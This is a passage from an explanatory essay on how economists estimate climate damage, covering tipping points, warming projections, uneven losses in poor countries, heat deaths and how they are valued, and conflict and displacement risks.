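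A break-even calculation for one year can miss this kind of damage. Suppose baseline income grows by 2% a year, each further degree of warming takes half a percentage point off growth, and the planet warms steadily by another 3°C over 75 years. People would then have about 2.5 times today's income, which is 42% below baseline but well above break-even. But by then growth would have slowed to 0.5% a year. If warming stopped there, income would rise by only about 65% over the next century, instead of sevenfold at the baseline rate. One more degree of warming would reduce growth to zero.

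Anything like this would depend on heat slowing growth permanently, and the evidence that it does is weak. Halstead thinks the effect on innovation would be small compared with everything else that determines growth, partly because researchers can use air conditioning. This is his own judgment rather than a measured estimate.

### How tipping points enter the estimates

All six sector studies that Halstead compares leave out tipping points. DICE-2023 accounts for them by adding a loss of 1% of output at 3°C. It takes this figure from a 2021 study by Simon Dietz and colleagues, which combined separate models of melting ice, thawing soils, weakening ocean currents and other changes. The study found that tipping points raise the social cost of carbon by about 25%.

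Dietz and colleagues also found that tipping points lower consumption by only about 1.4% at 6°C. Keen, Lenton and colleagues replied in *Estimates of economic and environmental damages from tipping points cannot be reconciled* that this does not make sense, because the Earth was last that warm about 40 million years ago. Dietz and colleagues had acknowledged that most of their numbers were probably too low. In one of their results, the collapse of the Atlantic currents that carry heat northward brings a net economic benefit, because it cools part of the world.

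Halstead doubted that result. He expected a collapse to dry the lands around the North Atlantic and weaken the monsoons in Africa and India, which could be terrible for farming. But he thought a collapse was very unlikely. Climate models gave a 1–5% chance of collapse at 4°C, and he put the chance of 4°C at about 5%, so the chance of both was at most 1 in 400. He warned that the models probably understate the danger.

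Later work suggests he was right to add that warning. Sybren Drijfhout and colleagues (2025) examined climate simulations that run well beyond 2100 and found that the currents eventually shut down in about 70% of those with high emissions and 37% of those with intermediate emissions. Most of the economic damage would therefore come after 2100, and calculations that end in that year would leave it out.

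The collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet could raise the sea by about 5 meters over a century. Halstead cites an estimate that coastal defenses against this would cost around $30 billion a year, only 0.04% of world GDP. But the estimate assumes that every country builds the right defenses in time. Detailed studies of the Thames, the Rhône delta and the Netherlands found that people might abandon more land than the estimate implies.

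The most extreme tipping point Halstead discusses is the breakup of low clouds. In some models, this happens if the carbon dioxide concentration passes about 1,200 parts per million, nearly three times today's level, and it warms the planet by another 8°C on top of about 5°C. None of the sector studies is useful for estimating the effects of that much warming. Halstead does not try to calculate the economic cost, but argues that emissions are now very unlikely to push the concentration that high.

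### The actuaries' 50%

The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, the professional body for British actuaries, warned in its 2025 report *Planetary Solvency* that the world economy could lose 50% of GDP between 2070 and 2090. This is the most pessimistic well-known figure. The institute wrote the report with climate scientists at the University of Exeter, including Tim Lenton.

In Inside Climate News' *An Economist's Dire Forecast About Just How Much Climate Change Will Impact GDP*, Lenton explained the 50% figure by saying that warming of 3–4°C would make such large areas less habitable that he finds it hard not to expect major social disruption, "and thus an economic breakdown". The figure does not come from a statistical estimate or a model of the economy. He suggested thinking of it as a "fifty-fifty chance", which makes it closer to odds than to a calculated loss.

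Actuaries often plan for bad outcomes they can't calculate precisely, and economists' models would miss a breakdown of society even if one were likely, so it is fair to consider the possibility. But a judgment that 4°C of warming could cause social breakdown is little evidence for any particular percentage, and people who cite the figure as a forecast treat it as more precise than it is.

Losing half of output this early would be worse than losing it in 2100, because incomes would have had less time to grow. If incomes grew by 2% a year for 55 years and then halved, they would still be about 1.5 times today's level. With 1% growth, they would be about 14% lower than today.

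Income per person is also a poor measure of this scenario. The actuaries put a loss of half of output in the same risk category as more than four billion deaths. If output halved while the population fell by 40%, output per survivor would fall by only 17%.

### The estimates against the break-even losses

The table applies each loss to 75 years of growth. A figure below 1 means that people would be poorer than today.

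| Estimate | Loss | Income at 1% growth | At 2% | At 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sector studies, 4°C | 5% | 2.0 | 4.2 | 8.7 |
| Weitzman's function, 4°C | 9% | 1.9 | 4.0 | 8.4 |
| Howard and Sterner, 4°C, with growth effects and catastrophes | 27% | 1.5 | 3.2 | 6.7 |
| Neal and colleagues, average | 40% | 1.3 | 2.6 | 5.5 |
| Weitzman's function, 6°C, or Dietz and Stern's steeper one, 4°C | 50% | 1.1 | 2.2 | 4.6 |
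| Bilal and Känzig, 3°C | 53% | 1.0 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| Neal and colleagues, Burke's formula | 86% | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.3 |

At 2% growth, only the estimate in the last row leaves people poorer than today, and it assumes that warming permanently slows growth, an effect extrapolated far beyond the data. At 1%, several estimates of the damage would nearly wipe out 75 years of growth. Confidence that incomes will keep rising therefore depends mostly on how fast one expects the economy to grow without climate change.

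### How likely 4°C is

Halstead reports that in 2015, the year of the Paris Agreement, the research group Climate Action Tracker estimated that governments' policies at the time would most likely lead to 4°C of warming. Projected warming has fallen a lot since then, although progress has recently stalled.

The UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) projected 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies, down from 3.1°C a year earlier. A change of method accounted for 0.1°C of the drop. The next report, published in October 2026, again projects 2.8°C under current policies, and 2.6°C if governments keep their pledges, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026). Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) projects 2.7°C under current policies, with a range of 2.2°C to 3.4°C.

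These central estimates are almost the same as the 2.7°C that Halstead used in 2022. He put the chance of reaching 4°C at about 5% and the chance of 6°C at well below 1%. A 5% chance of 4°C would add 0.3% of GDP to the expected cost of warming if the loss at 4°C were 6% of GDP, the highest figure in the sector studies, and 2.5% of GDP if the loss were 50%.

By a rough calculation, emissions would have to average nearly twice today's level for warming to reach 4°C by 2100, unless the climate is considerably more sensitive than the central estimate. According to UNEP's summary of its 2026 report, reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), every five years of emissions at today's level add about 0.1°C to peak warming. Another 75 years at that level would therefore add about 1.5°C to the roughly 1.3–1.4°C so far, for a total of just under 3°C.

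The first route has become much less likely. Under SSP5-8.5, the world would burn far more coal per person than it does now, even though solar power is already cheap. Halstead thought the chance of emissions that high was closer to 1 in 1,000 than 1 in 100. Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues, who designed the scenarios for the next generation of climate models, also consider such emissions implausible now, because of cheaper renewable energy, climate policies and recent trends. Neal and colleagues used SSP5-8.5 partly so that their results could be compared with earlier studies, and they acknowledge that the extra loss would be smaller under less severe warming.

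The second route is still possible, because people can't control how sensitive the climate is. Climate Action Tracker also notes that temperatures would keep rising after 2100 under current policies, so the world could still reach 4°C in the following century.

### High emissions usually require high growth

Emissions equal population times income per person times emissions per dollar of income. Population growth is slowing and emissions per dollar are falling, so scenarios with very high emissions mostly depend on very high incomes.

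In the SSP5-8.5 scenario, average income reaches about $140,000 per person by 2100, which implies growth of around 3% a year. At that rate, climate change would have to reduce incomes in 2100 by 89% to leave them no higher than today. A 40% loss would leave $84,000 per person, several times the current world average. Subtracting a 40% loss estimated for this scenario from an economy growing at 1% a year would be inconsistent, because the scenario's emissions are those of a much richer world.

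Halstead treats it as a general rule that the climate will probably change most in futures where people can best afford to adapt. The wealth assumed in SSP5-8.5 makes the scenario even harder to believe, since a world that rich would probably have developed cheap clean energy and could easily pay for it.

But the rule holds less well if the climate turns out to be very sensitive to greenhouse gases. Halstead cites a scenario called SSP3-7.0, in which emissions are high but incomes grow slowly because countries cooperate little and technology advances slowly. In that scenario, there is about a 5% chance of more than 4.6°C of warming by 2100. Growth of 0.5% a year would lower the break-even loss to 31%, so damage that a fast-growing world could easily absorb might leave people poorer than they are today.

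The other exception is an economic boom followed by a collapse. Halstead thinks there is more than a 10% chance that a catastrophe such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic will kill over a tenth of the world's people before 2100. Carbon dioxide from the boom would stay in the air long after incomes had fallen, and the survivors would have to rebuild in a hotter climate with far less money to adapt to it.

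## What GDP leaves out and who bears the loss

Average income can keep rising while warming kills millions of people and leaves some countries poorer. This is the main point of Charles Kenny's note for the Center for Global Development. He accepts that warming may have little effect on world GDP in 2100 but argues that this does not make warming a small problem.

### Kenny: the wrong measuring stick

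Kenny uses the American bombing of Vietnam as an example. Miguel and Roland could not detect its effect on poverty a generation later, although one campaign alone destroyed more than half of North Vietnam's bridges and killed at least tens of thousands of people. The world wars also have no visible effect on Germany's long-run income, nor does the Bengal famine on India's. Kenny argues that long-run GDP is "the wrong measuring stick" because bombing people is wrong for what it does to them at the time, whatever their country's income is decades later.

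If Kenny is right, a small loss of GDP in 2100 is weak evidence that warming is harmless or that the models are broken, because GDP recovers from many terrible things. He criticizes both the "lukewarmers" who cite small losses as a reason to do little and the "doomsayers" who expect a hotter Stone Age. Some readers used his figures but ignored his argument. A writer at Econlib, a free-market economics site, cited the note as evidence that the loss would be even smaller than 3% of GDP.

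The main reply to Kenny is that governments still need a common measure. A finance ministry with a billion dollars can spend it on sea walls, malaria nets or solar panels, and it can't choose among them by noting that all three prevent suffering. Other problems also do most of their harm outside GDP. Dirty air and poor health looked far worse than warming when Lomborg's contributors put a price on deaths. Kenny's argument is a good reason to count deaths and poverty alongside GDP, but it does not show where warming would then rank.

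### A 50% loss for one person in ten

Kenny writes that most economists would consider a 50% loss of income for one person in ten far worse than a 5% loss for everyone. Both take 5% off GDP if people start with equal incomes. The function that economists use for aversion to risk also measures aversion to inequality, so it can test his claim. The equal cut for everyone that would be as bad as the concentrated loss is

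s = 1 − [0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5^(1−η)]^(1/(1−η)),

where η is again how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. When η is 1, the formula becomes 1 − 0.5^0.1. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a world where the unlucky tenth earn only a fifth of what everyone else earns.

| | Everyone starts equal | The unlucky tenth start poor |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of GDP | 5% | 1.1% |
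| Equal cut that would be as bad, η = 1 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| η = 1.5 | 7.8% | 15% |
| η = 2 | 9.1% | 26% |
| η = 3 | 12% | 44% |

If people start equal, the concentrated loss is a third worse when η is 1 and nearly twice as bad when η is 2, so calling it "far worse" assumes a fairly strong dislike of inequality. Kenny's case is much stronger if the losers were poor to begin with. Halving their income barely reduces GDP, yet it is as bad as taking between 7% and 44% of everyone's income. Grist's *Deep thought of the day* pointed out that wiping out the whole of Africa, where nearly a fifth of the world's people live, would reduce world GDP by only 2–4%.

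### Losses in hot, poor countries

In most estimates, hot, poor countries lose the largest share of their income, but the size of the loss depends on how long the damage from heat lasts. Nath and colleagues compared three assumptions for 3.7°C of warming in 2099. The last column below gives the baseline growth a region would need for its income after 75 years to match today's.

| Effect of heat | Loss in sub-Saharan Africa | Growth needed to break even |
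|---|---|---|
| Level effect | 5% | 0.1% a year |
| Effect that lasts for years (their own estimate) | 21% | 0.3% a year |
| Permanent growth effect | 88% | 2.9% a year |

They estimate a gain of 0.6% for Europe, whereas a permanent growth effect would nearly double European income. They call their projections for the hottest countries "tenuous" because no country in the data has been that hot.

Burke and colleagues projected that warming would leave 5% of countries poorer in 2100 than they are today if baseline growth is fast, and 43% if it is slow. In their main estimate, average income in the poorest 40% of countries is 75% lower than it would be without warming, while the richest fifth gain slightly. These results depend on the assumption that warming permanently changes growth rates, and the extremes are hard to believe. According to *Climate determinism reborn* (2025), the same projections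 make the richest country four times as rich as it would be without warming.

Other methods give a smaller gap between rich and poor countries. Kamiar Mohaddes and Mehdi Raissi, two of Kahn's co-authors, estimate that warming could cut world income per person by up to 24% by 2100, with losses 30–60% larger than the average in hotter, low-income countries (Scimex's *Climate change inaction could slash global GDP* summarizes the study). At the 24% figure, those countries would lose about 31–38%, and they would need baseline growth of 0.5–0.7% a year for income per person in 2100 to match today's.

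Unless heat slows growth permanently, warming would leave a country poorer than today only if its economy were already close to stagnation. Some countries do stagnate for decades, and Madagascar and the Democratic Republic of Congo are poorer now than in 1960. Halstead, who is optimistic about the world average, thinks a significant fraction of low- and middle-income countries may end up worse off than today. He points out that this undermines a common reason for discounting climate damage, that its victims will be richer than we are.

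### Schelling's question

Thomas Schelling, a Nobel-winning economist who began writing about the climate in the early 1980s, argued that climate policy mostly transfers money from rich people today to the descendants of poor people today, because rich countries produced most of the emissions and poor countries suffer most of the harm. Tol (2026), in *The neglected contributions of Thomas C. Schelling*, restates the puzzle this raises. Rich countries give little aid to the poor and use border controls to keep them out, yet people there worry a lot about the grandchildren of the poor, who will probably be better off than the poor are today. Tol also asks whether people who do care about those grandchildren would help them more through aid than by cutting emissions.

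Aid has sometimes worked very well. Early warnings and storm shelters cut the death toll of a major storm or flood in Bangladesh from hundreds of thousands to hundreds, and malaria deaths in Africa fell by half, largely because of bed nets. Foreign donors paid for much of both. Growth also makes people less vulnerable, but according to Tol, in DICE and GIVE a degree of warming costs the same share of income however rich people become. He calculates that letting vulnerability fall with income would lower the social cost of carbon by about $34 per ton of carbon dioxide. If vulnerability rises with income, as some economists argue, it would rise by about $16.

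Few studies compare aid with emission cuts directly. Tol's study found that in some countries, but not all, a dollar of aid prevents more climate damage than a dollar spent on cutting emissions. The shelters in Bangladesh did not protect houses or crops.

Schelling's question reveals an inconsistency, but people can resolve it by giving more aid instead of caring less about warming. Emitting carbon dioxide also differs from withholding aid because the emitter causes the harm. Tol replies that stopping migrants at a border also actively harms them. If so, rich countries harm the poor in two ways, and neither harm justifies the other.

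### Deaths from heat

In *The mortality cost of carbon*, Bressler (2021) added deaths from climate change to an earlier version of DICE. He reviewed 100 studies and built a formula from the three that came closest to covering the whole world and allowing for adaptation. He projects that 4.1°C of warming by 2100 would cause 83 million extra deaths from heat between 2020 and 2100, after subtracting the deaths that milder winters prevent. The toll would reach 4.6 million a year by the end of the century, about as many deaths as obesity causes now.

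Deaths rise steeply with temperature, staying near 100,000 a year below 2°C but exceeding 4 million a year at 4°C. Holding warming to 2.4°C would cut the total from 83 million to 9 million. Current policies point to 2.7–2.8°C, so the 83 million figure describes a much worse case than the expected one. The range is also wide, and in Bressler's low estimate warming saves lives on balance.

Tamma Carleton and colleagues (2022), in *Valuing the Global Mortality Consequences of Climate Change Accounting for Adaptation Costs and Benefits*, used death records from 40 countries and allowed for the effect of heat to shrink as places become richer and more used to hot weather. If emissions are very high, they project about 73 extra deaths per 100,000 people in 2100. That would be more than 7 million deaths that year in a population of 10 billion.

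Carleton and several of her co-authors belong to the Climate Impact Lab, which published new projections in 2026. The lab's *Climate change could cause 430,000 more deaths annually by 2050* gives a figure about four times Bressler's for 2°C of warming, which he expected around 2050. About 391,000 of these deaths would occur in lower-income countries and 39,000 in higher-income ones, according to *Poor countries facing heat related deaths 10 times higher than rich countries*.

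Income explains much of that gap. Djibouti and Kuwait have similar climates, but Climate Impact Lab (2026) projects 55 extra deaths per 100,000 people in Djibouti and 25 in Kuwait, where more people can afford to keep cool. The paper also projects that income growth will prevent about 9 deaths per 100,000 people worldwide by 2050. That is nearly 900,000 deaths a year, about twice the 430,000 that remain. Places where incomes don't grow would not get this protection.

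Researchers disagree about whether warming will reduce deaths in cold, rich countries. Eco-Business' *Heat inequality* reports that the lab expects death rates to fall in places such as Scandinavia, in some cases by more than 70 per 100,000. But *Estimating future heat-related and cold-related mortality under climate change* projects that in 854 European cities, extra deaths from heat would outnumber the deaths avoided from cold if people do not adapt. With high emissions, the net increase would reach 45 per 100,000 by the end of the century, with an uncertainty range of about 1 to 106.

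Estimates of heat deaths depend heavily on assumptions about adaptation. After a heat wave in 2003 killed thousands of people, France set up warning systems and plans to protect the elderly. *Quantifying the contributions of climate change and adaptation to mortality* estimates that the same weather in a world 1.5°C warmer than before industrialization would kill about 27,000 people without the changes since 2003, and about 6,200 with them.

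Only some heat deaths are due to climate change. The London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine reports an average of 546,000 heat-related deaths a year in 2012–2021, but many of those people would have died of heat without any warming. The figure also does not account for deaths that milder winters prevented.

### What a death is worth

Economists price deaths by what people will pay for a small reduction in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their risk of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (2025) uses almost exactly that value per death, as does the GIVE model. Ten million dollars is nearly 160 years of average American income.

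Applying this to the whole world means choosing whether the value of a death varies with local income or is the same everywhere. Carleton and colleagues vary it with local income, as GIVE does. They also count years of life rather than lives, which lowers the value of an old person's death. They put the harm in 2100 at 3.2% of world GDP, including what people spend to protect themselves. If every death were valued at 160 years of world average income, their 73 deaths per 100,000 would come to about 12% of GDP.

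Bressler gives every life the same value. In his main case, a year of life is worth four times the world's average yearly consumption per person, and including deaths raises the social cost of carbon from $37 to $258 per ton. The social cost is $135 if a year of life is worth one year of consumption, and $789 if it is worth 16 years. He notes that a 2019 version of Carleton's study estimated the cost of deaths alone at $38 per ton, or $149 with all lives valued equally.

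Valuing lives at local rates makes sense when people are spending their own money, because a poor family may reasonably prefer food or schooling to a tiny reduction in risk at an American price. It is much harder to defend for harm that one country does to another. Bressler also points out that no government values its richer citizens' lives more highly in its cost-benefit analyses.

Putting a monetary value on deaths also changes the comparison with wars and pandemics. The table values each death at 160 years of average world income at the time, without discounting.

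| Event | Deaths | Share of the world's people | Value, in years of world income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza, 1918–1920 | 40 million | 2.1% | 3.4 |
| Second World War | 60–80 million | 2.6–3.5% | 4–6 |
| Chinese famine, 1959–1961 | 30 million | 1.0% | 1.6 |
| Covid-19, 2020–2021 | 15 million | 0.2% | 0.3 |
| Heat, 2020–2100, with 4.1°C of warming | 83 million | 0.8% | 1.4 |
| Heat, 2020–2100, with 2.4°C of warming | 9 million | 0.1% | 0.15 |

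These values are rough, because they are inferred from what people pay to avoid tiny risks, not a 2% or 3% chance of death. The 1918 influenza cut output in a typical country by about 6%, while the deaths were worth more than three years of income. Counting deaths clearly makes warming look much worse than GDP alone does, but it raises the estimated cost of the great catastrophes of the past even more. Counting years of life lost would widen the gap between those catastrophes and warming, because war and the 1918 influenza killed many young adults and heat mostly kills the old.

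However, the comparison depends on stopping in 2100, and heat deaths would continue after that, unlike deaths from the wars and the influenza. Another century at 4.6 million deaths a year would add 460 million deaths, or about 4% of the population, a larger share than died in the Second World War. Growing wealth and better protection would probably lower that rate.

### Nature, displacement and war

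Bressler counts only deaths from temperature. He leaves out infectious disease, hunger, floods and war because he found no global projections that met his criteria. Most estimates of lost output also omit several of these, along with damage to wildlife and ecosystems.

#### Ecosystems

Ecosystems rarely have a market price, and their value may rise as they become scarcer. Suppose that people's other consumption grows by 2% a year while nature provides no more than it does now, and that each 1% rise in the ratio of that consumption to what nature provides raises the relative value of nature by 2%. A loss of nature worth 1% of income today would then be worth 4.4% of income in 75 years. If people can easily replace what nature provides, that share barely rises or even falls. Economists have little evidence on how easily people could replace what a coral reef or a rainforest provides.

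#### Displacement

David Levine argues in an article for the Cato Institute that people can cope with mass migration. In the twentieth century, at least 0.36% of the world's population moved from the countryside to cities each year, and income per person doubled over the same period. He says this rate of migration is similar to projections for extreme climate scenarios. This is good evidence that cities can absorb large numbers of people. But most of those migrants moved toward better-paid work at a time they chose, whereas a family fleeing a flood may lose its house and savings first. GDP counts what the family earns in its new home but does not subtract the value of the home it lost.

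#### Conflict

If warming causes wars, the cost could be about as large as everything else in the estimates. According to the research on violent conflict described earlier, world GDP in 2014 would have been 12% larger without the conflicts since 1970. If warming increased conflict by a tenth and the cost rose in proportion, world GDP would fall by roughly another 1%, not counting the deaths.

Nobody knows whether a tenth is too high or too low. *Quantifying the Influence of Climate on Human Conflict* (Hsiang, Burke and Miguel, 2013) combined 60 studies and found that a moderately large shift toward heat or extreme rainfall raised conflict between groups by 14%. Halvard Buhaug and colleagues replied in 2014 that the studies were too different to combine and did not show a consistent effect. For *Climate as a Risk Factor for Armed Conflict* (2019), Katharine Mach and colleagues questioned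 11 experts from both sides. The experts agreed that poverty and weak governments had mattered much more than climate so far. On average, they put the chance that warming would substantially increase the risk of conflict at 13% for 2°C and 26% for 4°C.

Adding losses from conflict to an existing estimate can also count them twice. Panel studies already include the losses from any civil war that followed a hot year, so the correction is needed mainly in sector studies, which leave conflict out.

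Research has concentrated on civil wars because wars between countries have been rare since 1945. Halstead thinks that failed harvests could lead to civil conflict that then draws in neighboring states, and he finds this more plausible for India and Pakistan than for the United States and China. His best guess is that climate change has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of indirectly causing human extinction or a permanent collapse, and he struggles to get the figure above 1 in 1,000. He warns that many of the numbers behind this estimate are guesses, because almost nobody has studied them.
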